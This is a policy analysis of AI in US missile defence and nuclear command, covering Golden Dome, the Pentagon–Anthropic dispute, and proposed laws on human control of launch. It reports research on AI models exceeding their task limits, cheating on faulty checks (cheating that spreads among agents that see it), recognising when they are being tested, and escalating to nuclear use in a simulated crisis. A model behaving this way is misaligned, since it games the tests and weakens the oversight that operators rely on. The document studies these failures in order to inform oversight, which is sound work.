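Trump's Golden Dome order calls for ways to defeat missiles "prior to launch". The 2025 industry slides described the planned system as "integrated left-right of launch", which Defense One interprets as collecting and sharing intelligence long before an enemy fires. According to The New Republic, Guetlein went further in an interview with the *Washington Examiner*, saying that "left of launch counterattacks" would be a core part of Golden Dome.

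Golden Dome's software could plan both defence and offence without much new engineering. Suppose a satellite detects a North Korean truck preparing to launch a missile. The software could recommend waiting to intercept the missile. If its list of weapons also included aircraft and cyberattacks, it could compare interception with attacking the truck. Guetlein wants to reduce the cost of each missile destroyed, and a program with that goal might often favour bombing the truck, because one bomb costs less than several interceptors. The risk of starting a war would be much harder to include in the calculation.

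Such a program would give shared advice on air defence, aircraft and attacks on another country's nuclear forces. It would also have to rely on predictions, because an interceptor fires at a missile that is already flying, but the decision to attack a launcher depends on whether somebody is about to use it. Rhombus Power, a company that sells forecasting software to the US Air Force, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000 were accurate and 7,000 were wrong. The New Republic does not say that Golden Dome uses this software, but its record gives some idea of how often a forecast could be wrong.

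The plan for adjustable automation does not clearly extend to these attacks. Guetlein described it as a way to detect and intercept incoming threats, and a president would have strong political reasons to personally approve any strike on a nuclear power. But no public document excludes these attacks from the plan.

### No public route to nuclear launch

Neither Trump's order nor the written testimony of Berkowitz and Guetlein gives Golden Dome a way to launch nuclear weapons. The order asks Strategic Command to help assess the missile threat and choose places to defend. Berkowitz says the shield complements nuclear deterrence, and Guetlein mentions Strategic Command only as a partner. Unlike the interceptors of SAGE and Safeguard, the existing ones do not carry nuclear warheads, so even a fully automatic Golden Dome could fire them all without using a nuclear weapon.

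These documents cannot rule out a secret connection. The Pentagon has closely guarded the shield's design and refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office. But a data link to Strategic Command could not launch a missile by itself, and no published plan proposes giving the software launch codes.

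## General-purpose AI models in the US military

A military could move towards unified control by connecting its weapons through software, as Golden Dome would, or by using one commercial AI model for many unrelated jobs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI have sold the Pentagon large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and operate other software. The same model can summarise intelligence reports and plan a supply route, so a buyer has good reason to use it widely.

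### One system or many copies

A trained model is a very large file of numbers. Any number of computers can run their own copies at the same time, and the copies have no contact unless somebody connects them. Each copy's access depends on the network, data and tools that engineers give it. One copy might process intelligence reports but have no link to a weapon, while another handles only lists of spare parts.

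If the invented country ran one program with live connections to its missile batteries, armed drones and small nuclear force, an intruder who took over the program could reach all three. If it instead ran three copies of one model on three separate networks, an intruder in the drone network could not use that copy to reach the missile crews. The three forces would use the same model but would not share control or data.

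The three copies would still have the same flaws, because they contain the same numbers. If training had left the model prone to mistake an unusual radar report for an attack, officers on all three networks could receive the same wrong advice and take the agreement as confirmation. The same kind of common-cause failure can occur when one program reads both satellite and radar data. An enemy who found a message that deceived one copy could also try it on the others.

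Separate runs of a model repeat failings, though not every time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of its task in nine of 43 test runs. Two copies of a model may therefore give different answers to the same question.

Buying a second model from another company would remove only some of the shared flaws. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the same incident for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and found similar results in other companies' models. But the rates can differ greatly between models. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat to get a better score and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according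 to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first major AI company to agree to work on classified US military networks, in late 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. The military has used Anthropic's model, Claude, to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took over the department's AI work in August 2025 and found the terms too restrictive. He spent about three months putting hypothetical cases to the company.

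The quarrel came to centre on one of these cases, missile defence. Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help stop missiles flying towards the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025 and describes hypersonic missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer places it in January and describes an intercontinental ballistic missile. In the Pentagon's version, Amodei replied that officials could call Anthropic during the attack and work something out. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every contract text the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

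Michael's later account partly supports Anthropic. In a March podcast reported by The Republic, he said the company had offered him an exception for the hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm. He complained that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Amodei may still have given the answer that angered Michael at an earlier stage, but by Michael's account, Anthropic did not refuse to help with missile defence.

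On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A second dispute began the same month, when US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in an operation that made some use of Claude. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir, the contractor that supplies Claude to the military, how the model had been used. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic denies expressing concern.

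Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5:01 pm on 27 February to accept the new terms. Officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, to label the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to cooperate. Amodei repeated at the meeting that Claude could be used to automate missile defence. He refused the terms on 26 February, saying AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that he also pointed out that the supply chain label implied Claude was a danger to national security, while using the Defense Production Act implied it was essential to national security.

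President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, dates Hegseth's formal decision to 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, or by early September. Meanwhile, the military was using Claude in the war with Iran.

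Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply chain risk designation made under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges did not dispute that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

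Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported it in a brief (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the ruling is reversed, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

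### Who sets the permissions

The Pentagon decided which networks and data each copy of Claude could use. Anthropic set the contract terms and, through training, influenced which requests Claude would refuse. The Pentagon could not remove these trained refusals by changing Claude's access to networks or data.

The appeals court treated Anthropic's influence over Claude as a security risk. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Officials feared that soldiers might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Another law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), says the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery.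 The court thought it enough that the company had trained Claude and could in theory send updates.

The dispute resembles the "always/never" problem in nuclear command. The Pentagon wanted a model that would always work when lawfully ordered, and Anthropic wanted one that would never do two particular things. A refusal during a battle could be disastrous, but a supplier that cannot refuse cannot stop a customer from using its product for tasks the product can't do safely.

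Both sides also said they did not want the most extreme uses. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in February that it had no interest in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Yet Michael said in March that he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomy, giving the example of a laser that shoots down drones by itself to protect sleeping soldiers. The Pentagon therefore wanted at least some defensive weapons that fire on their own.

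The Pentagon did not ask to put Claude in charge of nuclear launch. Michael's question was about shooting down a missile that might have carried a nuclear warhead. A senior defence official told the *Washington Post* that no policy under consideration would give AI the decision to use nuclear weapons. An "any lawful use" clause removes a supplier's veto, but engineers would still have to build every connection to a weapon, and the government would still have to authorise its use. Under the clause, the same model could still advise on nuclear targets.

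The dispute may have made the military less dependent on a single model. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, though Michael said in March that some of them still had to prepare for classified work. Those terms decided which companies stayed, but accepting them is little evidence of which model is most reliable. In Gray Swan's tests, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, though the Pentagon may be using other versions.

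### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how such models behave when they control nuclear weapons in a game. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

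On each turn, both models assessed the crisis and predicted what the opponent would do. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers that ranked them. Both actions took effect simultaneously, and the side with the more aggressive one gained territory in proportion to the gap between them. A side won if its lead became big enough. Otherwise, the game could last up to 40 turns, or until an earlier deadline in 12 of the 21 games.

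Payne also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took it knew the escalation was unintended.

At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation, and how often it won.

| Model | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
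|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

A model reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose slightly less extreme actions and the accident rule escalated them. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had mostly held back for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical strikes just before the deadline and described them as "strictly limited" to military targets. The accident rule turned the strikes into a full strategic attack.

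No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

Two groups tested older models in 2024. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues found that several models were prone to escalation, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

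### Why the game is a poor forecast

The scoring seriously weakens these results as a forecast. A model gained territory by being more aggressive than its opponent, and the conditions for victory did not include the number of people killed. This gave players a strong incentive to escalate. Escalation had some downside because battles wore down both sides' forces, but a real leader would have far more to lose.

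The 95% figure may also overstate nuclear use. It counts every action at or above a certain level, and the scale ranks a threat of strategic attack higher than a tactical strike, so it could include a game with a strategic threat but no nuclear explosion.

Payne discusses the objection that the instructions primed the models for a Cold War. They described one side's leader as a cautious intellectual who feared looking weak and the other's as an unpredictable risk-taker, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not return. He replies that each model played both sides and that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. This shows that the instructions did not determine everything, but since every game used the same two leaders, it does not show how the models would behave with different instructions.

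Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, as they now have. No people played the game for comparison. Nobody proposes to let a language model decide on nuclear war, so the game tests a role models are unlikely to have.

GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns of one game against itself without going beyond nuclear signalling, so the Philadelphia Inquirer's report that the models "all quickly favored launching warheads" is too simple. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is the most useful result for a military buyer, because a model that seemed restrained in an unhurried test might give much more aggressive advice in a crisis with ten minutes left. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, raised a similar concern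 when he asked how far AI would influence the people who make the decision.

### Tests that models recognise

A buyer would need realistic tests to find such changes in behaviour, but current models often suspect that they are in a test. UK AISI, which examines models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow people to oversee models are weakening. In one UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

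Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study that compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This is the opposite of the worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

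The models' guesses about the test's purpose help explain the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which might mean ignoring a suspicious warning, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real work. A buyer could therefore use the test to help choose between two models, but not to predict how often either would fail.

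Developers do not always measure how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of its transcripts that such awareness had shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

For nuclear warning, mistaking a real attack for a simulation could be worse than the reverse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that real people were part of a simulation. A military would have tested its model on many simulated nuclear attacks, and no model has ever seen a real one, so it might dismiss real warning data as another exercise. Officers would then have to establish that there was an attack, whereas those who checked the false alarm of 1979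 had to establish that there was none.

### Agents that check one another

One possible safeguard is to have a second AI check the first, an arrangement UK AISI describes as typical for AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School study, tested what happens when agents can see one another's work. It included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents.

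The agents had to solve programming problems in which one automatic check was faulty. Correct code failed this check, and agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of those who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

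An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second.

The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it had seen the check accept a cheat.

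These were programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are indirect evidence about military work. They suggest that separate copies become less independent once they can read one another's work. If one agent wrongly labelled a radar track as hostile and the system accepted the label, others might copy it. A second agent would be a better check if it received the original radar data and could not see the first one's answer. Vaid's results partly support this. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem, but the effect almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

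### Could such a model be certified?

Certified nuclear command equipment has to do exactly what its designers intended, and no developer can yet promise this for an advanced AI agent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers cannot guarantee their systems will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents show those systems sometimes do not.

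Strong evidence that a model rarely makes dangerous errors would take many tests. If a model makes a dangerous error with probability p each time it is used, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, a tester needs enough error-free tests to bring this chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/p tests. That means about 3,000 tests without an error for a rate of one in a thousand, and about three million for a rate of one in a million.

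Even a failure rate of one in a million might be too high for air defence, since Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. For nuclear crises, nobody has enough real examples to check the first assumption, and the OpenAI study suggests that the second is often false. A new version of the model would need new tests. The Pentagon could keep an old version, but it would miss the improvements that made AI attractive.

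The military may also have fewer people to do the testing. According to Liang, the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds. But a Senate draft would make the same office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts.

There are strong reasons to use these models anyway. They can now do long and difficult tasks, use other software and work in teams, and a commander can give them a new job in ordinary language instead of waiting years for a new program. This flexibility is the basis of Michael's complaint about exceptions. The former officials who supported Anthropic noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos for its cybersecurity skills after banning the company. Jack Shanahan said in February 2026 that language models were "not ready for prime time" in national security. Models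 have become much more capable since then, but the evidence from December shows that they have also become harder to test.

A military can get many of the benefits of a general-purpose model without certifying it for every possible task. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. A general-purpose model could serve as a component with a narrow task, like the invented country's radar program, which has no link to a launcher. Testers would still need to measure how often it misled the officer at the screen, but they would not have to prove that it would never misuse a launcher.

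The most useful agents would need wider access. An officer who wants one plan for fighters, drones and missile batteries has to let an agent read the data for all three. If the officer also lets it send approved orders to them, that copy of the agent becomes a single system operating across all three kinds of weapon. This could happen one permission at a time, without anyone deciding to unify control. Nuclear weapons are harder to add this way because a staff officer cannot hand over the launch codes.

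## Laws and pledges on human control of nuclear launch

Written rules, like launch codes, are a barrier to putting nuclear weapons under general-purpose software. Since 2022, several nuclear states have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launch, and the US Congress is considering a law that would ban machines from deciding to launch. Most of these rules cover that decision, and far fewer cover the data and advice a president receives or the software that transmits the order.

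### Promises by governments

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains the broadest American promise. As Common Dreams quotes it, the United States will keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a very similar commitment that summer in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American promise covers warning and advice, but it does not keep AI out of those steps. It requires a person to take part but does not specify how much that person must be able to check.

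Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain under human control. Shanahan takes their agreement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must not replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch, but the leaders mentioned only the decision, not its execution. Their agreement was also a political statement with no means of inspection, and Biden left office two months later.

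In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that contain AI. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it. Their votes suggest that both would rather set their own rules. The votes are weak evidence that either country wants machines to launch nuclear weapons, since Washington had already promised not to allow that.

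In February 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon said that a human stays in the loop on decisions to employ nuclear weapons. It did not mention informing those decisions, which the 2022 promise also covered. The Pentagon may have narrowed the promise deliberately, or it may only have been giving a journalist a short answer.

### The 2024 statute

Congress first legislated on the matter in the defence act for fiscal 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section names three safeguards: how the weapons function, the checks that an order comes from a legitimate authority, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The third is the closest the statute comes to restricting shared execution, because it concerns what happens after the president has decided.

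Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the measure keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control". The text is weaker than that because it uses "should", sets no penalty and makes nobody responsible for checking compliance. It also describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, provided that the military takes particular care. Congress therefore encouraged the use of AI in two of the steps that shape a president's decision.

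### Trump's memorandum and the missing directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The public text does not contain the word "nuclear". The memorandum replaces the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), issued under Biden, and its "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. Trump therefore appears to have cancelled an internal rule that covered more than the launch decision, though a classified annex, due within 90 days, may have restored it. The promise in the 2022 posture review may still stand as policy, because the memorandum does not mention that review.

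Two other passages favour sharing. One requires agencies to make their AI tools available "to support multiple missions where possible", and the other requires them to set up exchanges of data and models that work across separate secure networks. Neither concerns weapons, but both make it easier for different missions to use the same data and model.

The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it, which a human on the loop could satisfy. However, it defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", and a program with release authority would be hard to fit into that definition.

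Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have issued one privately.

The Pentagon's old directive on autonomous weapons relied on a demanding senior review, with exemptions, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

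Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. One of his reasons was Golden Dome. He hopes its orbiting interceptors could hit a Chinese missile before it releases decoys. He wants rules that distinguish levels of risk and are updated more often.

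### The Senate's proposed ban

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. It would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Liang reports. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as the committee's first attempt to regulate this technology, but the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the version the committee sent to the full Senate, has a section on using AI agents "at scale and speed".

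The committee mostly followed the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's nuclear ban covers "autonomy" as well as AI. This is a useful precaution because a machine like the automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet planners rejected would need only a timer and a fixed rule, and its owners could deny that it was AI. The ban also begins with an exception for anything "provided in another statute", so a later Congress could permit a particular system without repealing the ban.

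Other members of Congress have drawn the line elsewhere:

- A bipartisan bill from 2023, U.S. Congress' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". It did not become law.
- Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposal of March 2026 would prohibit the use of AI for "the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons", as the Office of Sen. Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) summarises it. Without the words "decision to", this could also cover software that carries out a president's order.
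- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand went furthest, in U.S. Congress' *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Her bill would ban AI for the targeting of nuclear weapons, according to Liang, and the U.S. Senate's text lists any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications among "high-consequence" applications. The committee left the targeting ban out.

The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme for reporting AI incidents, and its *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a framework for deploying AI models faster. Neither article mentions a nuclear ban. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid, so the ban could easily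 become a bargaining point.

The proposal was not yet law in early December. In July the Senate had failed, by 50 votes to 46, to open debate on its bill, after Democrats objected to the military action against Iran and to the bill's cost. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain because the two chambers had yet to negotiate a common text. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle the bill together with defence spending. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. If the old Congress does not finish the bill before the new one meets in January, its supporters will have to start again.

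### One system, tested against the rules

Suppose the United States builds a single system that merges satellite and radar data into one missile warning, fires air-defence interceptors automatically while an officer watches and can stop it, and ranks nuclear options for the president. The president chooses an option and authenticates the order, which missile crews then check against sealed codes, as they do now. The system has release authority over air defence but only advises on nuclear weapons.

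No public rule now in force clearly forbids this, though the 2022 promises come closest. If the merged warning went straight to the president without an officer assessing it, no human would be involved in an action critical to "informing" the decision. Adding one officer would solve this problem, even if that officer saw only the program's output. The UN resolution's call for human oversight could be met in a similar way.

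Opponents of the system could object under Section 1638 that one program now reads both kinds of sensor. This argument is weaker because the section's three named safeguards do not include independence between sensors.

Air defence has its own exemptions. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons that intercept sudden or very large attacks from senior review, but only for the local defence of bases, ships and vehicles with people in them. A national shield would probably need the review. The Coons-Reed bill removes the restriction to local defence, so a supervised shield could escape the bill's review rules altogether. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a House bill that would require human control of intentionally lethal strikes. That bill would probably not apply either,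 because shooting down a missile is not intended to kill anyone, although air defences can kill people unintentionally, as Patriot crews did when they killed friendly airmen in 2003.

The Senate ban would allow the nuclear advice, since the president still decides. Gillibrand's bill could stop the program from choosing nuclear targets. The Coons-Reed text might require a review of the advice software's design and testing, but the reviewer would be Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who wants more automation.

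Under shared execution, the system would have a fourth job, sending the president's order directly to the missiles. The phrase "positive human actions" in Section 1638 would weigh against removing the crews, and the 2022 promises would require a person somewhere in the process. The Senate ban would not apply, because the machine would be carrying out a human's decision.

| Rule | Merging warnings and ranking options | Automatic air defence | Sending the president's order to missiles | Deciding to launch |
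|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French promises, 2022 | Allowed with a person involved | Not covered | Allowed with a person involved | Ruled out |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Ruled out |
| Section 1638 | Welcomed, with care | Not covered | Needs "positive human actions" | Against US policy |
| Pentagon statement, February 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Ruled out |
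| NSPM-11, public text | No nuclear rule | Left to Directive 3000.09 | No nuclear rule | No nuclear rule |
| Senate committee's ban (proposed) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |

Even the last column has a gap. A president could order in advance that the system launch if it detects an attack and nobody answers. Government lawyers might argue that the president made the decision and the machine only recognised the conditions. Opponents would reply that judging whether an attack is real is the most important part of the decision, and that the machine would be making that judgement. The opponents' reading seems to me closer to the plain meaning of "decision to initiate", but the phrase allows both.

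### Is a human in the loop enough?

People who think the present rules are too weak worry about the information the president would receive, even if no machine ever holds the launch codes. In the hypothetical system, one program would shape both the warning and the options, so a president with perhaps ten minutes to decide would have little basis for disagreeing. Having a human crew in the loop did not prevent the Tornado from being shot down in 2003.

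A rule that requires only a human in the loop also treats very different procedures alike. An officer who telephones the radar stations meets it, and so does one who presses "accept" on a finished assessment. Michael Klare fears that people will keep the final say over very little, and that could happen without anyone breaking such a rule.

Stricter rules also have drawbacks. If lawmakers defined AI broadly, a ban on all AI in nuclear command would probably outlaw the fixed-rule programs that already combine early-warning data. It could also block software that detects when a sensor begins to fail. Gillibrand's targeting ban might block a program that finds a way to destroy the same target with fewer civilian deaths, one of the benefits Congress had in mind in Section 1638. In air defence, requiring human approval for every shot could let missiles through.

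Verification is even harder. Russia cannot tell from a satellite photograph whether an American officer assessed a warning or merely forwarded it. Engineers could change the software after an inspection, and no nuclear state is likely to let a rival inspect its command system at all. A strict treaty might therefore restrain only the states that chose to obey it. This is a good argument against relying on treaties, but a weaker one against domestic law, because Congress can send inspectors with security clearances.

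A domestic rule could also regulate connections between systems instead of AI itself. It might require separate programs for satellite and radar data, give officers direct access to both sources, and forbid any link from the advice software to the launch equipment. The military could keep most of the useful tools, but the hypothetical system would break the rule in its first job. Inspectors could check compliance by tracing networks and permissions, without deciding how much human judgment is "appropriate". They would need staff and money, but the Pentagon wants to shrink its testing office.
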